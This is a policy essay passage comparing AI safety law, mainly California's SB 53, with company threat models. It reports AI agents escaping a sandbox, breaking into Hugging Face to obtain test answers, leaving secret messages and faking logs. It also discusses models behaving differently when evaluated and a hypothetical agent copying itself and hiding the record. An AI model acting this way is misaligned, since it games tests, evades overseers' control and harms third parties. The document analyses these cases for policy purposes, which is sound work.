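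The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military used an unsupervised AI agent to attack an enemy's power grid and caused enough damage, the attack would fit the definition unless it was lawful. That presumably means lawful under American law, since the enemy's law would almost certainly treat the attack as a crime. The exclusion would not cover an allied government that did the same, or California's own police. A developer that sells to the Pentagon therefore depends on the meaning of "lawful", the same word that caused so much trouble in the Pentagon's contracts.

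### The Hugging Face breach

An incident tested SB 53 within seven months. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, escaped their isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the hacking test.

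SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the Hugging Face breach with the four kinds of incident the law covers. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after a loss of control. Nobody was hurt in the breach, so only the fourth kind could apply. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

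Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet some of those conditions but were much less sure that it met all of them. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That description seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task, and apparently not an attack on a real company.

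On August 10 an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an investigation that found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. The secret messages and faked logs make the case for deception much stronger than it was in July, but the state would still have to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

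Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for requiring a report only if an incident was deceptive or dangerous, because regulators often need the report to find out whether it was. They recommend making developers report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is hurt. Weapons inspectors similarly investigate missing chemicals even if no one has been poisoned.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about reporting. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without deception or injury. Lawyers could still have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased, and the mandatory audits might not have prevented the escape.

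California has since moved back toward the vetoed SB 1047. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had told agencies to draft safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had rejected two years earlier. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). On November 18 the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53.

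California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports a claim of public nuisance, a much older concept that courts have applied to polluted rivers and blocked roads. Neither claim requires a minimum of 50 victims. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

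### Other states and Congress

Illinois legislators passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the Hugging Face breach would pose the same difficulty in all three states. Copying definitions makes compliance easier for developers but also spreads drafting mistakes.

Congress could preempt the state laws, replacing them with a single federal one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

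The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes it as a uniform national standard for reporting catastrophic risk, meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee in September. That month, senators were negotiating a separate draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. SB 53 has remained in force.

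In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's SB 53. The idea that a developer should manage catastrophic risks under a published framework has moved from Anthropic's own policy to California law and then to Anthropic's federal proposal.

The proposal addresses a weakness in SB 53, under which the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured. Anthropic would make the theft itself reportable. Anthropic also opposes federal preemption of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its proposal.

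### The compliance documents

Anthropic now has two frameworks, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and which addresses SB 53 and other regulations. In its announcement, Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law's requirements.

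| Risk | SB 53 | EU Code | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | OpenAI, voluntary (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Research only |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Yes, along with sabotage | Research only |
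| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | No | As a cause of loss of control | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |

The differences suggest where Anthropic and the governments disagree about what is dangerous. Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for automated research, which could speed up every other risk, but California's definition doesn't include it. The compliance framework includes radiological weapons and manipulation, which Anthropic evidently didn't think needed thresholds in its own policy. The voluntary policy also omits cyberattacks, which is more surprising because Anthropic's models are so capable at hacking. The company studies cyber risk separately, though, and its June proposal made offensive cyber operations one of four priorities for Congress.

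Anthropic seems to have added manipulation to its compliance framework because of European rules. The December announcement, which was mainly about SB 53, did not list manipulation, but by July 23, 2026, a summary of the same framework on Anthropic's Transparency Hub did. Manipulation is covered by the EU Code but not by SB 53, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to take effect in August 2026.

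OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers all of CBRN and adds loss of control to the risks that the voluntary Preparedness Framework tracks. Its definition of loss of control includes the same four crimes as SB 53, in the same order, but SB 53 lists such conduct separately from evading control.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The company dropped that category in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. Three months later, the EU's Code listed harmful manipulation, a risk close to persuasion, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI signed the Code, so it now has to assess that risk for European regulators.

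### Attention and paperwork

The laws have clearly led companies to write about more risks, but it is harder to show that they changed the companies' work. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which its voluntary list does not. But Anthropic had been testing its models' nuclear knowledge with the NNSA since 2024 and announced its nuclear classifier a month before Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI's governance framework likewise names radiological and nuclear risks but leaves them out of its upper tiers.

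METR's template shows how easily a company could produce the required document without doing much new. It is a complete framework for an imaginary developer, with a key showing which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. It has a bracketed note to "add justification" where the developer should explain the timing of its tests. METR warns that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. Some of the template's text draws on METR's survey of existing company frameworks, so a developer that used it would comply with the law partly by copying its competitors' earlier promises.

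The laws did add some duties with practical effects. The summaries of internal risks give California officials information about models the public can't use, which often include the most capable ones. But officials must keep the summaries confidential, so outsiders can't judge their quality. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

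Making a developer's safety framework binding may matter more than adding another risk to it. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework mostly risked bad publicity. Now a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework or lying about following it. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

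Developers can still openly abandon commitments in their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. According to KQED, a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

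The public also learned about the Hugging Face breach mainly through voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its account and let outside investigators in, but limited them to an 18-day period and excluded questions about how well its safeguards and response had worked. A reporting law with a lower threshold could have entitled the state to a report, although SB 53 requires such reports to include little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

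Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Those definitions determine who has to comply. The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to reconsider its 50-person threshold, its single-incident requirement and its requirement of no meaningful human oversight on their own initiative.

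## Legal categories compared with technical threat models

SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety framework but lets them set their own thresholds, so the legislature and each company both decide part of what counts as dangerous. Scholars disagree about how much of this the law should decide.

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that AI developers should rely more on law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, should refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for a government. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of legal alignment, which includes giving AI systems legal rules to follow, teaching them judges' methods of interpretation, and modeling their duties on those of employees or trustees.

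Both groups write mainly about what an AI system does, whereas a usage policy governs what people do with it. Their arguments still largely apply to usage policies. Kolt and colleagues count these policies, and classifiers such as Llama Guard, among the places where AI companies already use law.

### Arguments for legal categories

According to the argument from legitimacy, somebody has to set limits that users can't remove, because an AI system that does only what its user wants will help a criminal as readily as anyone else. If a company's employees set those limits according to their own values, a small and unrepresentative group decides for everyone. Legal limits have a better claim to bind the public because legislators have to win elections and courts can strike down the laws they pass.

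O'Keefe and colleagues use Google's Gemini to illustrate the danger of company values. In early 2024, Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and many people took the pictures as evidence of the politics of Google's staff.

A legislature gives its authority to a whole rule, including the exceptions. When Anthropic borrowed the EU's ban on manipulation and dropped the conditions about harm, it produced a rule that no parliament had voted for. Legislators who criminalize an act also haven't decided that a chatbot should refuse to discuss it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) adds that laws can carry the biases of dominant groups and lag behind social change.

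O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that they claim only that law in a republic is more legitimate than any other single source of values. That seems right, but it helps a company only to the extent that the company keeps what the legislature wrote. It also depends on which legislature wrote the law. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to democracies under the rule of law, which excludes the Chinese rules behind DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies. A text can also look legal without having any public authority. Anthropic's first published principles for training Claude drew on Apple's terms of service as well as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

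Another argument for using legal terms in a policy is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what a rule forbids before they act. Users can look up a legal term in constitutions, statutes and court decisions, which are public and which lawyers broadly agree are the right sources. Past cases show how a rule applies to difficult facts, and a court can settle a dispute about its meaning. Ethics has no comparable set of agreed sources and no court to settle disputes.

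Court decisions can clarify a term in a company's usage policy only if the company uses the term in its legal sense. Without knowing whether it does, an aid worker could read every decision on "material support" and still not know what Anthropic means by it.

Hernandez Delgado objects that an AI system that follows only the letter of the law may find a loophole that defeats its purpose, while one that follows the spirit has to work out that purpose, which takes the same contested moral judgment that law was supposed to replace.

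Kolt and colleagues answer that every rule in ordinary language is ambiguous, including the ones AI companies write, and that lawyers at least have tools for handling ambiguity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further and argues that law and alignment have the same structure, since people in both fields try to guide future decisions through language. A judge who reads a statute for its purpose must also respect the text and earlier decisions and give reasons, so the judge's task is narrower than deciding what is good for humanity. But this reply works better against vague principles than against technical rules, because a classifier rule against explaining how to purify a particular chemical needs little interpretation.

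Legal categories can also help institutions coordinate. When a model contributes to an attack, the developer, a regulator, the police and perhaps a court have to respond. Courts and agencies must use legal terms, so a developer that uses the same ones can send reports that officials understand. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest going further by having government AI agents refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it follows the law.

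Shared definitions also spread mistakes, as with the incident definition that three states copied. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related problem with their own proposal. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interpreted a statute, that judge would face enormous pressure, and one mistaken ruling could do harm everywhere. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from across the country. The panel would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, but its rulings would still change the behavior of millions of agents almost at once, whereas police departments and companies usually adapt to a new ruling slowly and unevenly.

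### Arguments against legal categories

Criminal law mostly describes things that people have already done to one another. A list of existing crimes will therefore miss harms that AI systems may cause in ways nobody has tried. It will also miss acts that, as Kolt and colleagues point out, are harmless when a person does them but damaging at an AI system's speed or scale.

Lawyers can reply that law also contains broad standards, such as reasonable care, that cover conduct nobody foresaw. California's attorney general needed no new statute to accuse OpenAI of public nuisance. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe research that suggests a weakness in such standards. When jurors decide whether someone was negligent to skip a precaution, they care more about how common the precaution is than about whether it was worth the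 cost. In a new industry, a precaution that no company takes could therefore seem unnecessary to a jury, however cheap and effective it would be. (Language models asked the same questions showed the same tendency, so replacing the jury wouldn't help.)

Law is also slow. The United States took more than eight years to implement its version of the Wassenaar control on intrusion software, while OpenAI went from preliminary evidence about Astra to a "Critical" rating within weeks. Kolt and colleagues note that one advantage of referring to law is that the reference updates automatically when legislators amend the statute. That doesn't help if legislators don't act, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

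Governments also exempt themselves from many of their own rules. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about this, because a government staffed by obedient AI agents would not have to persuade human employees to carry out illegal orders. Their remedy, AI agents that follow the law, works against immunity because immunity protects an official from a lawsuit but leaves the rule in force. If a police department told such an agent to search a phone without the required warrant, the agent would refuse, even if nobody could successfully sue the department afterward.

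Requiring an AI agent to follow the law does not stop it from doing things the law exempts. American computer crime law exempts lawful hacking by intelligence agencies, so a law-following agent would carry it out. The president and the Justice Department can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an agent to refuse to follow such an interpretation. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law partly because it thought the law on surveillance had gaps.

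Another difficulty is that people rarely expect perfect enforcement. Legislators can set a strict speed limit because they know the police will ignore drivers who are slightly over it or rushing to a hospital. Software can apply the limit every time. Participants at the workshop discussed what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of European privacy law. Rules that regulators rarely use could be enforced routinely, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement.

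O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI system shouldn't follow every law to the letter and that murder matters more than jaywalking. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, also referred to "some defined set" of rules rather than all laws. Somebody has to choose that set, and a commenter on the early version asked whether it would be better to directly encode what people want. If the company chooses the laws, its own values again influence the rules, although the public can at least see which statutes are on the list.

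### The comparison with content moderation

Social media companies have applied law to their users' words for decades, and their experience shows what is missing when a company does a court's work. Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who has written several studies of that experience, notes in *Internet Platforms* that copyright and defamation still produce new disputes despite being old subjects. She argues that if legislatures and courts leave such questions unclear, nobody can reasonably expect a platform to do much better.

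Fear of liability can lead companies to restrict more than the law requires. The Hoover Institution's *Who Do You Sue?* describes how governments can "launder" their power through platforms, sometimes without meaning to. When a legislature makes a platform liable for illegal posts, the platform deletes lawful ones too, to be safe. The person who wrote a deleted post then has trouble complaining to anyone, because the state applied the pressure but the company made the decision. An AI developer that faces fines has the same reason to refuse borderline requests.

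A chatbot's refusals are harder to notice than a platform's deletion of posts. Whoever wrote a deleted post has a copy, and some readers may have seen it, but a refusal leaves no text to compare with the rule, and usually only the user knows about it.

A defendant in court learns the charge, sees the evidence, can have a lawyer, and can appeal, while a blocked user may get only a one-sentence message. So brief a message can hide unfairness as well as error. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from its training data that men commit more violent crimes, and so refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. A judge who reasoned this way would probably have to leave some trace of it in a ruling, whereas a classifier produces a score without reasons.

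Companies can supply some of these safeguards themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, made up of independent experts, makes binding decisions about individual posts. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) assessed how well AI models protect free expression. A board like this could not review millions of refusals, but it could decide a few difficult ones in public and give designers precedents to follow.

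Content moderation also shows that companies usually restrict more than the law requires. Most spam, gore and bullying is legal, and a platform that allowed all of it would lose its users. The US government often can't restrict this material itself, and Keller (2025) argues in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* that laws aimed at "lawful but awful" speech conflict with the First Amendment. If American AI companies restricted only what was illegal, much of this material would be unrestricted.

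Limits that go beyond the law can easily become too broad. Earlier work had found that vague company rules unduly restricted speech. In *That Violates My Policies* (2025), The Future of Free Speech tested eight chatbots on controversial but lawful requests. Some models had become more willing to engage, but the organization still called the rules "vague and shifting".

The public may want such limits anyway. According to FIRE, an American free speech group, people surveyed in 33 countries supported strict guardrails on what AI can create, whether companies or governments imposed them. This complicates the argument from legitimacy, since a company that sets stricter limits than the law does might be doing what most people want, although constitutions protect speech partly because majorities often want to restrict it.

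### Threat models under the same tests

Company threat models have weak legitimacy because nobody votes on them and few people are qualified to check them. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons depends on there being only a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the people best able to judge the threshold are mostly those same specialists.

They also give poor notice when companies keep the details secret, as with the indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Companies have a good reason for this, since a published list would show weapons designers what to avoid typing. But secrecy also hides mistakes, and a company can change a classifier's cut-off overnight without telling anyone. Kolt and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rules companies use to train their models, because the public never sees many of those rules.

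Commercial interests can affect a threat model when a company chooses the baseline for measuring uplift. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to compare it with current rivals rather than older tools. That comparison might also be the right one, so outsiders can't infer a bad motive from the choice alone.

Threat models avoid some of the weaknesses of legal categories. They can apply across jurisdictions, since the steps for making a pathogen are the same in France and Japan. A threat modeler can treat a government as a possible attacker, as many in cybersecurity already do, although a company may hesitate to say this about a government that is its customer. Threat modelers can also update their analysis as soon as the evidence changes.

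The greatest advantage of technical threat models is that experiments can test parts of them, as the laboratory trial with virology novices did. No experiment could show that Congress was wrong to call a grenade a weapon of mass destruction, because Congress was assigning a penalty rather than making a prediction.

Critics can answer that nobody can test the events that matter most, and that trials of written and practical work have already produced different results. Hernandez Delgado describes another problem, "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully during an evaluation and differently afterward. This criticism is aimed at law-following AI, but a model that hid its abilities during a test could also stay below a capability threshold, so choosing between law and threat models does not solve the problem.

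### An agent that copies itself

Suppose a delivery company runs a downloadable model as an agent on its own servers and tells it to keep the schedules running without interruption. The agent then copies itself to another server and starts running there too.

If an AI agent guesses the password to a stranger's server, the legal category seems clear, because a human who did this would have committed unauthorized access. The statute doesn't bind the agent, which isn't a legal person, but the Institute for Law & AI describes a "Fictive Approach" that avoids this problem by treating the agent as if it were a legal person.

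The case is harder if the agent rented the server through the company's own cloud account, which it had permission to use. An employee who did the same with company software would probably have committed no crime. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, fits better. Kolt and colleagues note that agents must stay within their authority and sometimes have to ask for clarification. But these duties are mostly a matter between the company and its agent, and the company may not know that the second copy exists.

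Someone might ask whether the agent meant to avoid being shut down. Workshop participants were evenly split on whether a human's mental state is what the person experiences or whatever best explains the person's behavior. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the second view. On that view, an agent that copied itself and then deleted the record of the rental would look much more like it was trying to escape than one that reported the new server in the morning.

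A threat modeler would care less about who owned the server than about whether the company could find the copy and stop it. A rented server may therefore be more dangerous than a stranger's, since the stranger might notice an intruder, while a small extra charge on a large cloud bill could go unnoticed for months. The Hugging Face breach makes this concern less speculative.

The threat model is better here, but it still requires authorization. Ordinary cloud software copies programs between servers all day to handle changes in demand, and a filter that blocked every copy would stop the deliveries. The company therefore needs a record of which copies it has approved, which is a more specific form of permission than access to the cloud account.

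### Lawful persuasion at scale

Suppose a campaign group uses a model to hold private conversations with two million voters about a ballot measure. The model identifies itself as an AI, names the group, and makes only true statements. It responds patiently, with well-informed arguments adapted to each voter. If the conversations change one vote in a hundred, that is 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

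By assumption, the campaign breaks no law. An American law banning it would face First Amendment problems. The EU's ban on manipulation would not obviously apply either, because it covers deceptive and manipulative techniques that risk significant harm. European Commission guidelines, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues quote, extend the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". That would matter if the model learned during training that frightening lonely people worked best, but honest argument still wouldn't count as manipulation.

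Company policies offer little guidance, since Anthropic has dropped its rule against personalized vote targeting and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion.

A threat modeler could measure how many people change their minds, how long the effect lasts, and whether the model persuades better than a human volunteer. They could also estimate cost, which is probably the largest change, since no campaign could afford two million long conversations with trained staff. But someone has to define the harm before any of these measurements can become a threshold. Changing voters' minds with true arguments is roughly what campaigns are for, yet many people would see a danger to democracy if only one side could afford the model, or if half the electorate talked to one company's model.

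No measurement can determine how much honest influence is too much. A company that set a limit would be making a political decision about elections, and it has less authority to do that than to set limits on nerve agents. The lack of a legal limit is only weak evidence that the practice is acceptable, because legislators wrote election law for campaigns that had to pay for every conversation.

The company could ban the parts that are easier to condemn, such as hiding that the speaker is an AI, and publish what it learns about the rest so that legislators can act on it. Another option is "middleware", which Keller's *Lawful but Awful?* favors for social media because it lets users, rather than platforms or governments, control the legal speech they see. A voter could set her phone to refuse political conversations with AI. This would protect people who know they want protection, but probably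 not those whom the model persuades most easily.

### An essay that is legal in only one country

Insulting the king can bring up to 15 years in prison per offense in Thailand, while the First Amendment protects the same words in the United States. Suppose two Thai students, one in Bangkok and one in Chicago, each ask a chatbot to improve an essay that mocks the king.

Kolt and colleagues list several ways to choose the applicable law, including the location of the developer, the servers, the user or the people affected. If the company goes by the user's location, it helps one student and refuses the one in Bangkok, who could get around the refusal by disguising her location. If it goes by the location of its headquarters in California, it helps both students and may help the one in Bangkok commit a serious crime. If it follows the strictest law that might apply, Thai law will limit what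 Americans can use the system to write about the king.

A user's location does not fully determine which country's laws they can be punished under. Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, translated parts of a banned biography of Thailand's king while living in Colorado. He was arrested when he visited Thailand, and in 2011 a Thai court sentenced him to prison for the translation.

Treating law as more legitimate than company values gives no clear answer, because the company still has to decide whose law counts. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights law as one possible standard for harder cases. UN human rights experts have criticized Thailand's law, so that standard would favor helping both students. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that chooses which laws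 to obey could weaken the rule of law. An American company that overrode Thai law would be choosing among laws on a large scale, even if it had good reasons.

A policy based on a threat model of catastrophic harm would allow both essays. The only serious risk is to the student in Bangkok, and the AI model could warn her about the law and let her decide. This seems the best available answer, although a company with an office in Thailand might be afraid to adopt it.

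Disagreement between countries matters much less for the most serious harms. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, so a company that refuses to help make sarin has little need to consider where the user lives.

### Mixed designs

Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law a "lower bound" for safe AI, meaning that it is necessary but not enough. A company could build on this by using law to set the outer boundary of its policy and threat models to set the thresholds and filters within it. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause sets the same outer boundary but adds no thresholds or filters.

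Parts of such a design already exist. Anthropic's usage policy forbids chemical weapons in general terms, while its classifiers screen for particular steps toward making one. SB 53 makes a similar division.

In a mixed design, law mostly plays the role that Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, compares to an umpire calling fouls from above. People need to be able to read the rules that apply to them, so the legal part of a policy should name the law, the country and the date of the version it uses, and state which exceptions the company keeps. For example, Anthropic could write that "material support" has its meaning in US law on a certain date, except that it covers any violent group, not only designated ones. The clause would be longer, but the aid worker could find out whether it applied to her. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers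 of AI agents to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they do so.

The company should also publish its threat model, including the baseline for uplift. It should report how often each filter misses dangerous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, including how often it does so for the groups it affects most, such as chemists. Where the details must stay secret, someone outside the company should check them, as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons. The company should announce and explain any change to a threshold.

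Neither part supplies a procedure for people the system misjudges. A blocked user needs an explanation and a way to show that the work is legitimate. Before a company closes an account or calls the police, a person should look for the evidence of intent that a filter usually lacks.

Legal categories and technical threat models will sometimes conflict. An engineer with an export license who uses Llama to check her missile drawings breaks Meta's rule, but her work may pose no new danger. A company could keep such a rule in its contract without spending money on a filter to enforce it. By contrast, a locksmith's request for a way to bypass a pharmacy's security is lawful but dangerous to answer. The company should block such requests by default and offer access to people it has verified, without treating them as suspects.

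A company with two sets of reasons could also use whichever suited it, citing the law to serve a profitable customer and a threat model to refuse an unpopular one. Publishing in advance which takes priority would make this harder. Large customers are a more difficult problem because they can bargain the inner limits away. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic, and SB 53 would not have prevented it, since the law lets developers weaken their own frameworks.
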